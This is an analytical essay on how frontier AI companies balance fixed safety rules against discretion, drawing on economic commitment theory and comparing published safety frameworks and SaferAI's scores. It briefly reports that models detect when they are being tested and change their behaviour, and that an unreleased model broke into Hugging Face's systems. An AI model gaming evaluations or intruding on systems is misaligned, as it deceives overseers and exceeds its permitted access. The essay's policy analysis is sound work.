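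A company acting in good faith can also meet a measure of the wrong thing, as Karnofsky fears Anthropic did when it concentrated on protecting its model weights. Rost cites evidence that leading models can detect, with up to 80 per cent accuracy, when someone is testing them, and that they adjust their behaviour. An honest company could therefore publish a reassuring score that doesn't show how its model will behave in use.

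Rost compares this with nuclear inspection. An inspector can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium, but a test of an AI model can show only that it has an ability, not that it lacks one. The researcher therefore can't directly check the limit he cares about, that nobody should release a model able to guide a novice to a weapon. He can check whether the company ran a certain test, hired outside experts, and switched on the filters, but he may end up with good information about procedure and little about danger.

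A company can't easily fake whether a model is on sale, because anyone with an account can check. The old pause commitment appealed to outsiders partly because they could see whether a company had stopped selling a model without needing inside access. It is harder for them to tell whether a company has stopped development, because it can train a model and use it internally without anyone outside seeing.

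Checking can also do harm. If a company publishes exactly how its filters recognize dangerous requests, attackers learn what to avoid. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay argued that published detection methods could also end up in the training material of the models they are supposed to catch. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* lists tensions between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs of costly signals. So outsiders with good reason to ask for a check should not always ask for publication.

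These objections apply more to badly chosen rules than to rules in general. A company that tunes its filters to a published list at least leaves a list, a score and a set of filters that outsiders can later compare. If it had promised to use its judgement instead, they would have much less evidence to show that it broke its promise.

### Should a policy assume bad faith?

Karnofsky does not design policies around companies where nobody values safety, because he thinks such a policy would have to specify almost everything. He does not think anyone yet understands the risks well enough to do that without creating more of the rigid rules he wanted to remove. He would like it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every policy change hard.

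Critics answer that outsiders do not know which companies those are. Outsiders can see that a policy has changed, but the reasons are largely known only inside the company, and a company that made the change for bad reasons will still offer good ones. Karnofsky himself adds "I claim" when he describes Anthropic as full of people making a genuine effort to reduce risk. He is in a position to know whether that is true, but most of his readers are not. They can, however, see the financial stakes. One commenter on his essay was astonished that people had written such long replies without mentioning how rich Anthropic's leaders stood to become when the company went public. A financial interest does not prove bad faith, but outsiders cannot be expected to ignore it.

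Outsiders may also find that they are bad at judging character. After the revision, a reader of Mowshowitz's post called himself clearly incompetent at evaluating trustworthiness and said he would no longer take anything Anthropic published at face value. He was also distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI, which he thought had laughed at the idea of safety. Other companies will learn to promise less if outsiders are angriest with the companies that promise most.

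If a voluntary policy cannot restrain a company acting in bad faith, the researcher has reason to want a limit outside the company's control rather than accept the company's discretion. Such limits are currently rare. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, used to head policy research at OpenAI. He told Fortune, as The Decoder reports, that companies are working out the norms by themselves and that no one is forcing them to work with third parties.

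Some provisions, such as a notice period, would constrain a careless company without much hindering a careful one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state to give 90 days' notice before leaving. If an AI company promised that any weakening of its policy would take effect only after 90 days, it could still correct a bad rule, but the company with the late filters could not use a revision to escape an eight-week delay. Karnofsky pressed for his own revision for about a year before it appeared, so a 90-day wait would hardly have mattered to Anthropic. A company could break this promise too, but everyone would be able to see that it had. The notice requirement did not stop North Korea from leaving the treaty in 2003.

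## How much should a company bind itself, according to theories of commitment?

For decades economists have argued over whether a central bank should follow a fixed rule or decide as events unfold. Scholars of international relations have asked how a state can get a rival to believe its promises. Both groups studied a problem that AI companies also face. Whoever makes a promise will know more, and may want something different, when the time comes to keep it.

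### Plans that are best only in advance

According to Fischer (1988), supporters of monetary rules had trouble answering a simple objection until 1977. If a rule required a sensible policy, a central bank without the rule could adopt the same policy, and could also change it if circumstances changed. Discretion therefore seemed at least as good as any rule.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the case for binding commitments with an example about houses on a flood plain. Suppose society is better off if nobody builds there, but once people have built, the best choice is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. A government that always does what is best at the time will build the dams. People can predict this, so they build the houses. If they had known that the government would never build the dams, they would have stayed away, and society would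 have been better off, even though building the dams was the best choice once the houses were there.

Time inconsistency arises when a plan is the planner's best choice at the time of the announcement but not when the time comes to carry it out. Patents raise this problem. Once somebody has invented a product, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

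Kydland and Prescott illustrate the logic with a two-period model. The government chooses a policy in each period, and people's decisions in the first depend partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. When the second period arrives, a government with discretion treats those earlier decisions as fixed. The best plan would also account for how expectations of the second policy affect the first decisions. Discretion and the best plan lead to the same policy only if that effect is zero or makes no difference to society.

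Their main application was inflation. They assumed that

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation),

where λ is a positive number. If λ is 0.5 and people expect no inflation, 4 per cent inflation lowers unemployment by two percentage points. A government that cares about jobs will be tempted. But people learn to expect the inflation, and then it no longer creates any jobs. Inflation settles at a rate so high that the government doesn't want to push it above what people expect, and unemployment is back at its natural rate. A government that had to keep prices stable would have had the same unemployment without the inflation.

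Kydland and Prescott received the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics for this article and one other. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains why the result was surprising. Kydland and Prescott found a problem even where everyone had the same tastes and the government shared their goals, so neither a greedy despot nor conflicting wants could explain it. They wrote that policymakers should follow rules, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil".

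The company with the late filters could have this problem even if everyone in it were honest. Suppose its product managers know that if the filters are late, the leaders will launch with partial safeguards, because by then that will be the sensible choice. The managers then have less reason to prioritize the filters, so the filters are late and the leaders launch. If the managers had believed that the leaders would delay the launch, the filters might have been ready on time.

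So a company can have good reason to make a promise that will later look pointless to keep. This supports the commenter on Karnofsky's essay who compared the pause commitment to nuclear deterrence. But the reasoning applies only if the promise changes how somebody behaves. If rivals would race just as hard and staff would work no faster, time inconsistency gives the company no reason to bind itself.

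Kydland and Prescott thought rules in a democracy should probably be simple, so that any departure would be obvious. They also suggested making rules slow to change except in an emergency. For instance, Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years. The 90-day notice period for weakening a safety policy is a milder version of this delay. The exception for emergencies would cause problems, since a company whose rival is about to launch will be inclined to call that an emergency.

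### Binding part of the way

A central bank that followed a rigid inflation rule could not help much if an oil shock threw people out of work. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) considers a compromise in which society leaves the decisions to a central banker, but appoints one who cares more about inflation than society does. People expect less inflation from such a banker, which lowers actual inflation. But employment varies too much when shocks to the economy are large.

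Rogoff showed that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation. If the banker starts with society's priorities, a slight shift towards fighting inflation brings a real gain and does almost no harm, because the banker's responses to shocks were already about right and change only slightly. As the shift grows, mistakes in those responses become more serious. A banker who cared only about inflation would be as inflexible as a strict rule.

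An AI company could do something similar by giving launch decisions to an officer who worries about misuse more than its shareholders do. This would offset some of the pressure to launch while still letting the officer use what she knows. But if she worried enough, she would never approve anything, and a ban would work just as well. The model also assumes that she keeps her job after an unpopular decision, but the company's board may remove her.

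An escape clause allows for the extreme cases. The government appoints the strict banker but keeps the right to dismiss him, though using that right would do the government some harm. In ordinary times the harm would outweigh the benefit, so the banker does as he thinks best. After a very large shock, the government would accept the harm and dismiss him. The banker knows this and gives way, so the government may never have to use the clause. The harm has to be large enough to deter the government in ordinary times, which is why METR's suggested clause, with its embarrassing disclosures, is closer to the theory than a clause a company can use without consequence.

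The penalty for breaking a promise also discourages people from making one. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, point out that abandoning a stronger commitment to an exchange rate brings a larger penalty, and consider this a key reason policymakers hold back from making one. A company that expects to need an exception will likewise prefer a weak promise. Outsiders who raise the penalty for breaking promises may therefore get fewer promises, unless someone can require companies to make them.

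Commitment is also a matter of degree because people may not keep the rules they adopt. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, describe a central bank that makes the best possible plan, is tempted to abandon it, and gives in with a fixed probability known to the public. Under full commitment, that probability is zero. Similarly, the value of a pause commitment that a company can revise depends on the chance that the company will still have it, and follow it, when it applies.

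### When only the company knows

Discretion is useful because the company knows things that outsiders can't verify. If everyone could see how dangerous a model was, a policy could specify what to do in each case. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) likewise asked how much discretion society should allow a central bank that has private information about the state of the economy.

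*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies the best set of choices for someone who is tempted to spend too much today but also expects to learn something about her needs that nobody else can see. If she knew exactly what she would need, she would do best to lock away the right amount and leave herself no choice, while if she were never tempted, she would do best to keep every choice open.

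They found that the best arrangement always requires her to save some minimum amount. This is the only restriction she needs if, roughly, the probability of a need does not fall too steeply as the need gets larger. Many common probability distributions meet this condition. When the probability does fall too steeply, a more complicated rule can do better, but it still includes the minimum. They assume throughout that her needs have an upper limit.

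Their model also covers a government that likes public spending more than its citizens do. Citizens value a budget at θU(g) + W(c), where U(g) and W(c) are the benefits of public and private spending, and θ is how badly the country needs public services that year. Only the government sees θ, and it acts as though the need were θ/β, where β is less than 1. A smaller β means a stronger bias.

Suppose, for illustration, that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.8. When the true need is 1.2, the government wants to spend what citizens would want at 1.5, the highest possible need. When the need is above 1.2, the government wants to spend more than citizens would want in any year, so there is no reason to allow that much. The formula from Amador and colleagues sets the best cap lower, at the amount that is right for a need of 1.25. The government reaches this cap whenever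 the true need is 1.0 or more, and the average need in those years is 1.25. If the bias were stronger, with β at 0.6, the cap would fall to the amount that is right for a need of about 1.07.

A company tempted to launch too early is like this government. The equivalent of a spending cap is a rule that the company must always meet a minimum set of safeguards but can choose among stronger ones. The company will occasionally be right to want to launch with less than the minimum, but a biased company will ask to do so much more often than the facts justify, and outsiders can't tell when it is right. Under the rule, the head of safety could still decide which kind of filter to use or whether to add account monitoring, but she could not decide that the model needed no protection.

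The tempted saver in the model can enforce her own rule by putting money where she can't reach it until later, but a company with a revision clause can still change its rule. Amador and colleagues deliberately left out payments that vary with what the decision-maker does, so their model doesn't cover fines. The conflict between commitment and flexibility would disappear if outsiders could verify what the company knew, because they could then make the rule depend on that information.

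### Tied hands and sunk costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a country's leaders to make their intentions believable. They can tie their hands, by setting up a penalty that they will suffer later only if they fail to follow through. For example, a leader who publicly promises to defend an ally will face anger at home if she abandons it. Or they can sink costs, by doing something expensive immediately, such as mobilizing troops.

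A published pause commitment ties a company's hands, however loosely, because the company loses some trust if it breaks its word and nothing if it keeps it. Money spent on an outside security test is a sunk cost. The company can't recover it by launching or by waiting, so the spending doesn't directly affect which it should do. Outsiders can only use the spending to infer what sort of company would be willing to make it.

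Some actions do both. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that a state has to pay for mobilization whatever happens, but mobilization also improves its chance of winning a war. Bluffing is possible in his model, unlike in models where signals work in only one of the two ways. Finishing the filters early would also do both. The company could not recover the money it spent, and its promise would be much easier to keep without the eight-week wait. This could give outsiders some reassurance even if they doubted the company's motives.

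Ancient Greek city-states tied their hands by exchanging hostages to back up peace agreements. In the 1950s and 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about nuclear strategy, developed the idea and made it influential. He argued that a threat is most credible if it leaves "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". But Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states rarely follow this advice. He examined the main crises of the Cold War and concluded that leaders kept their commitments flexible because they feared being dragged into the wrong war.

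The case for flexibility in nuclear strategy does not carry over directly to AI companies, because their promises are different. A state that ties its hands may have to start a nuclear war, and flexibility lets it hold back, whereas flexibility lets a company that has promised to pause go ahead. If going ahead is the greater danger, the fear that kept statesmen flexible is a reason to bind the company. The comparison favours discretion only if holding back would itself be disastrous, for instance because a reckless rival would take the lead.

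### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented only to show how the arguments fit together. A company's model crosses a capability threshold before the safeguards listed in the company's policy are in place. Launching the model is worth +4 to society with probability 0.3 and −6 otherwise, and only the company can see which. Holding it back is worth 0. A careful company weighs only the value to society and any penalty it would face. A biased company also counts a private gain from launching, which is 8 at first and 11 in a harder version.

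| Arrangement | Careful company | Biased, gain of 8 | Biased, gain of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full discretion | 1.2 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Escape clause, penalty of 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −3.0 |
| Escape clause, penalty of 6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reviewer who is right 90% of the time | 1.08 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The table shows the average value to society. With full discretion, the careful company goes ahead only in the good case, which gives an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The biased company always goes ahead, because even in the bad case it values the outcome at −6 + 8 = 2. The average value to society is then 1.2 − 0.7 × 6 = −3.0. An outsider who doesn't know which company she faces should prefer discretion to the strict rule only if she is more than 71 per cent confident that the company is careful.

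Now suppose the company may go ahead without the safeguards if it pays a penalty. The penalty is a transfer, such as a fine paid into a public fund, so society loses nothing by it. The careful company will pay up to 4 to launch in the good case, and the biased company will pay up to 2 to launch in the bad case. With any penalty between 2 and 4, both companies go ahead in the good case and hold back in the bad one. The outsider gets 1.2 without knowing which company she faces or which case it is in, as long as she can see whether it went ahead without the safeguards.

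The clause is less attractive if the penalty isn't a transfer. Suppose the company loses 3 through damaged trust or wasted work, and nobody else gains it. Society then gets only 1 in the good case instead of 4. The average is 0.3, which is only slightly better than under the strict rule.

The penalty stops working if the private gain is too large. If the biased company stands to gain 11, it will pay up to 5 to launch in the bad case, while the careful company will pay no more than 4 to launch in the good case, so no penalty can stop the first launch and allow the second. With a penalty of 6, the careful company holds back a model that would have done good, while the biased company pays the fine and launches the same model. In general, a penalty can stop the bad launch and allow the good one only if the private gain is less than 10, the difference between the good case and the bad one.

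Requiring the company to spend money in advance wouldn't prove its sincerity here. Before either company knows which case it is in, freedom to launch is worth 1.2 to the careful company and 5.0 to the biased company with a gain of 8. At a price of 3, only the biased company would buy that freedom. A sunk cost identifies the careful company only if that company loses less from the test, as a company with good filters does when hostile experts attack its system.

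A reviewer can deal with the larger gain. Suppose the company needs approval from an external reviewer who judges the case correctly 90 per cent of the time. The careful company asks only in the good case, and the reviewer wrongly refuses one request in ten, so society gets 1.08. The biased company asks every time, and the reviewer allows a tenth of the bad launches, so society gets 0.66. Requiring approval is better than discretion unless the outsider is more than about 97 per cent confident that the company is careful.

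But 90 per cent accuracy is a demanding standard for a reviewer. If the reviewer were right less than about 78 per cent of the time, a biased company would do more harm than good on average, and the strict rule would be safer. The calculation also assumes that the company can't influence the reviewer or choose a lenient one.

The results depend on two other numbers that people disagree about: the probability of the good case and the value of holding back. If the good case had a probability of 0.6, even the biased company would do no harm on average, and the outsider would have no reason to prefer the strict rule to discretion. The value of holding back may also differ from 0. If holding back let a careless rival take over the market, and society lost 2 as a result, the outsider should prefer discretion once she is more than 36 per cent confident in the company, instead of 71 per cent. This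 is the argument about rivals in Karnofsky's essay, and its strength depends on a loss that nobody has measured.

### Where AI companies differ from central banks and states

A government statistician can measure inflation and compare it with the central bank's target. If a company launches a dangerous model, the harm may not appear for months, or ever, because most such models would not be misused catastrophically straight away. Outsiders may then conclude that the launch was safe. A penalty for using the clause avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on how the launch turned out. But outsiders still need to know that the model crossed the threshold, and the company usually runs that test.

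Setting the penalty requires at least a rough idea of the benefits, the harm and the private gain. Economists can compare monetary rules using records from many countries and years. Even so, Kydland and Prescott thought that nobody had a well-tested theory of economic fluctuations, and that governments should stick to steady policies, such as constant growth of the money supply, until somebody did. Someone worried about the grey zone might want the same caution from AI companies, but it is less clear what a steady policy would be for them, since people will disagree about whether it means not launching or continuing to launch as before.

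Central banks also make similar decisions repeatedly, so people can learn whether they keep their word, but a company may cross a particular threshold only once. Schaumburg and Tambalotti assume the public knows the probability of giving in, which nobody could estimate from one case. Reputation is also a weaker penalty if the company doesn't expect to need anyone's trust afterwards.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss this problem for the United States, which might want to assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. States usually hold one another to their promises because they will have to deal with each other again. A state that gained overwhelming power might no longer care about those future dealings, so an aggressive state could act with restraint until it had that power, then break its word. A company would gain a smaller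 advantage, and a government could still regulate it, but it could also keep the promises that were easy to keep and then break one that became hard to keep.

Averages can also be misleading when the harm is permanent. In the example, a biased company with the 90 per cent reviewer does more good than harm on average. If the bad case were worth −20 instead of −6, and the company were still eager to launch, the average result for society with the same reviewer would be −0.32, which is worse than under the strict rule. A central bank that makes a mistake can change interest rates at its next meeting, but setting a better penalty after a pandemic would not help the people who had died.

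Patell and Guest describe another difficulty, the power shift problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made the potential gains much larger. If the benefits, the harm and the private gain of 8 in the example all grow tenfold while the penalty stays at 3, the biased company gains 20 from launching in the bad case, so it accepts the penalty and launches. The penalty would have to be between 20 and 40 to work as before. A penalty set as a share of the company's revenue would keep up better than a fixed sum, provided revenue grew as fast as the stakes did.

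The people may change as well, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. In many models of signalling, a state is either aggressive or restrained and stays that way. But governments get new leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps most of all when they are about to become very powerful. An outsider who was 97 per cent confident in a company's founders might have much less confidence in whoever runs it when the threshold is crossed.

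Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make a promise difficult or impossible to break later. These don't depend on a penalty remaining large enough or on leaders staying the same. For an AI company, the closest equivalent would be to give an outside body control over its launches. The company would then need that body's consent even when launching was the right choice, and it could no longer correct a bad decision by itself.

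## How do existing policies divide rules from discretion?

The economic models support a minimum set of safeguards, freedom to choose above that minimum, and a penalty for going below it. Published policies contain parts of this design, but companies set firm rules on different matters. The table compares the policies of four of the leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) and of G42, a smaller company in the United Arab Emirates.

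The first column follows the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026. The other columns follow the 2025 versions of four other companies' policies. METR and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research group SaferAI, both quote these versions, but the companies may have revised them since.

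| Clause | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with 2021 tools | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | Model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario | "Quantitative thresholds" that it "may utilize" | Help for someone with "only introductory biology experience" |
| Safeguards named in advance | Security practices for High models; nothing for Critical ones | Security levels; misuse measures it "may include" | At the critical level, access for "a small number of experts" | "Appropriate information security standards" | Misuse measures for levels 1 to 3, not level 4 |
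| Pause | "Halt further development" at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Has conditions for halting deployment and development | "We will stop development" if it cannot mitigate a critical risk | "May temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Has conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Who decides | The CEO "or a person designated by them" | Review by an "appropriate governance function" | A leadership team | Unclear | Has a risk committee of four named officers |
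| Who revises | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates | Meta, after observing models in use | Provides for updates | Provides for updates |
| What a rival's conduct permits | Weaker safeguards, if still "more protective" than the rival's | Weighing added risk against competitors' models | A lower risk rating, if a rival's model already enables the attack | SaferAI reports no clause | SaferAI reports no clause |

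OpenAI sets two thresholds. A High model makes an existing danger much worse, and a Critical model creates a danger without precedent. The Critical threshold for AI research shows how hard it is to write a measurable rule that also gives early warning. One way to cross it is to improve models by a whole generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anyone with the company's records could check this, but only after those months had passed. The other way is to build a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which might happen sooner, but two honest assessors could disagree about whether the company had one.

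When a policy contains numbers, they usually describe the amount of harm rather than test results. xAI sets its misuse threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept, so an outsider can't use these figures to work out which test result should make the company act.

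The safeguards get vaguer as the danger rises. OpenAI lists the security practices it requires for a High model, from multi-factor authentication to outside audits. For misuse, it only gives examples, such as training the model to refuse or checking who its customers are, and says these are not a checklist. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found this version clearly better than the old one but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI generally didn't say how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked. OpenAI lists no safeguards for a Critical model, its highest level, where they would probably cost the most. G42 also lists none for its highest level, and neither did Anthropic's earlier policy.

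OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards for models at the Critical level, but it must halt further development if a model reaches that level before it does. This is sensible because the company doesn't have to guess at safeguards years ahead, yet can't continue development just because it hasn't written any. The weakness is that OpenAI also writes the standard that ends the halt, and the clause doesn't require it to publish the standard, get a second opinion, or wait. If it were in a hurry, it could quickly write a lenient standard and resume development.

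OpenAI is the clearest of the five about who decides. The chief executive or their designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members to one-year terms, and the company notes that the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. Policy changes follow the same process, with no waiting period. If the company with the late filters had these rules, its chief executive could amend the policy and approve the launch in the same week, and only the board could overrule her.

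### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself for a particular kind of danger if another developer releases a system with a high risk of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it commits to sharing information to support its claim that they are.

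Suppose the company with the late filters had promised to stop 99 per cent of attempts to get weapons advice. Its half-finished filters stop 90 per cent, and its rival's stop 60 per cent. Under a clause like OpenAI's, it could confirm the rival's figure, announce the change and launch. That might be the right decision, since anyone who wanted the advice would probably try the rival first. But the company itself would judge whether the overall risk had risen. With the rival's model already on sale, almost any release would seem to add little risk.

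METR's escape clause requires a company to admit publicly that its own work is no longer safe. OpenAI has to announce only that it is making an adjustment, and it can add that the overall risk has hardly changed, because it may adjust only if it believes so. A company would find OpenAI's announcement much easier to publish in the week of a launch, so the duty to announce will do less to discourage adjustments.

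Under Meta's wording, a rival's release may mean that Meta's own model never crosses the threshold, so the company would have nothing to announce. Google DeepMind assesses its thresholds relative to "widely available" models. SaferAI found that the third version of Google DeepMind's policy, unlike the second, also lets the company justify a deployment by comparison with competitors' risk. OpenAI's clause is easier to check than either, because its capability threshold is always measured against the tools of 2021 and the company must say so publicly if it lowers its safeguards.

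OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, the factors it considers include the baseline risk from other companies' models. The conditions on adjustments don't apply to that judgement, so the group could find weak filters sufficient partly because other companies' filters are weak, and OpenAI would not have to call this an adjustment. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so a careful reader might still notice.

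Some researchers fear that clauses like these will let safety standards fall across the industry, since each company measures itself against the others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors take fewer precautions. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival partly addresses the researchers' concern. Two companies that both adopted it could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain the more protective. Both could still lower their standards to just above those of the most careless developer with a comparable model, and neither would have to raise them again when that developer improved.

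### A rewrite that has yet to appear

In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated back to 2023. Its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the break-in. They included closer monitoring, which requires about 20 per cent extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

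In the 2025 version of the Framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update it again before any model reached the Critical level. But on 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, a judgement it made under the existing Framework. The announcement has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. This may satisfy the halt clause, which leaves open where OpenAI has to specify those safeguards.

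OpenAI does not seem to have published a rewritten Framework by 18 November 2026. That day it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes what it had changed since the break-in. It now uses safety cases, holds a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use or from employee use to the public, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. These practices may well be stricter than the 2025 text, but they are easier to drop because OpenAI can change a practice described in a post without amending its policy.

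The post is looser than the Framework on one point. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the Framework the group reviews every deployment in scope. This isn't necessarily a retreat, because the post also covers decisions made long before a launch. But if an employee and a manager disagreed about whether the group should have reviewed a particular decision, the employee could cite the Framework and the manager could cite the post.

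OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet California's and Europe's legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The newer document covers smaller disasters, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It contains no clause about rivals, and it requires OpenAI to publish material changes, with its justifications, within 30 days.

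The Preparedness Framework has no such requirement, although OpenAI attached a change log to the 2025 version. In the log, OpenAI says, for example, that it dropped safety drills because it was moving to continuous testing by people who attack its safeguards. It doesn't mention the "dedicated workstream" for finding new kinds of risk, which it had promised in the first version and which SaferAI points out is missing from the second.

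### SaferAI's scores for twelve policies

SaferAI's researchers scored all twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of two researchers first scored each company on each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, and two colleagues then reviewed the scores for consistency. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, along with quotations and suggested improvements.

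Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and OpenAI was second with 33. G42 scored 24, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's policy, which is a reason for caution about G42's third place. A policy that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

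| Area | Median | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

SaferAI suggests an explanation for the differences between the rows. Banks and airlines worked out long ago how to run a risk committee or an internal audit, so a low score for governance may mean that a company chose not to adopt known methods. Methods for analysing risks from AI, however, may not exist yet.

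The companies keep the most discretion over whether to pause development. No policy scored above 50 per cent for its commitment to stop development when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25 or less. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the top score. That score seems too high for xAI, whose clause begins with "may" and applies only if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". METR found no condition for halting development in xAI's policy.

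Few policies provide for anyone who can challenge management's decisions. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on this measure, and all twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards later. They are more specific about security, where the best policy scored 74 per cent, than about preventing misuse, where the best scored 40 per cent. No company sets a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as the share of jailbreaks that may succeed. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 per cent, and policies mostly describe these safeguards as research in progress. Google DeepMind, for instance, writes that it is "actively researching approaches" to models at its highest level of misalignment risk.

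Two companies revised their policies while SaferAI was working, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. It had also removed its draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

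Google DeepMind made similar changes between the second and third versions of its policy. Under the second, it would respond to a model that accelerated AI research to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate. The third refers to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The second also named three internal councils that reviewed Google DeepMind's decisions, which the third replaces with the "appropriate governance function". Either company may have had good reasons, and its practice may have improved while its text got weaker. Anthropic published extensive reasons when it dropped its pause commitment, so people could at least debate whether those reasons were good.

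SaferAI acknowledges the limits of its method, which scores what companies wrote rather than what they did. A careful company that publishes little will score lower than a careless one with a detailed policy. Amazon came first on security partly because it filled nearly three pages with specifics such as encryption standards, but those pages can't show whether a thief would get in. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even one set too high. Other surveys rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead.

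The comparison with older industries also sets a demanding standard. Airlines and nuclear operators learned from decades of accidents, and SaferAI says that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Anthropic's policy scored highest, but SaferAI assessed the version before the 2026 revision, which is no longer in force. More importantly for the argument about discretion, the researchers scored "we may consider" below "we will" from the start, so their results show how much companies have left to judgement but can't show that they have left too much.

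The 54 per cent figure shows that at least one company was willing to publish each provision, but not that any company could keep all of them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are far from any threshold gives up little by making promises. Some of the best provisions might also conflict. For example, Naver's board or its risk committee makes the final decision, while at OpenAI the chief executive does, and anyone writing a single policy would have to choose between them.

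### Which discretion is worth keeping?

The case for developer discretion is strongest in interpreting test results and in controlling a model that might act against its makers. OpenAI combines test scores with "holistic judgment", and it would be foolish to forbid this when a model may have memorised the answers. Nobody has a proven method for controlling a much more capable model, so any methods listed in a policy would mostly be guesses. Karnofsky's experience with Anthropic's security rules shows what happens when a company has to follow such guesses.

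Uncertainty about models does not explain why a company leaves out who makes the decision. Google DeepMind could have kept the names of its three councils in its policy and updated the text whenever it reorganized. Naming the decision-maker would tell the legislator from the earlier sections whom to question and make it harder for executives to blame a process afterwards, although OpenAI's policy shows that it doesn't restrain that person.

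Publishing reasons for changes is nearly as easy. OpenAI has already agreed to do it within 30 days for its compliance policy, so it could hardly argue that doing the same for the Preparedness Framework is unworkable. A company might need to withhold a detail that would help attackers, but it could still explain why it had replaced "will" with "may". Outsiders could then compare that explanation with what the company did next.

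A fixed testing schedule costs a little more, and a badly chosen interval would waste some money and staff time, but it would not force a company to stop a launch. Naver evaluates its models every three months, or when their performance has increased sixfold, while seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on how often they test.

Companies can't be certain what their rivals will do and may need to respond to them, but they could do so openly. Meta could first rate its model against a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does, and then explain whether another company's release justified weaker safeguards. OpenAI could apply its duty to publicly acknowledge such changes whenever the Safety Advisory Group relies on what rivals have deployed. Both companies could still launch everything they can launch now, but outsiders would know when a rival's carelessness had affected the decision.

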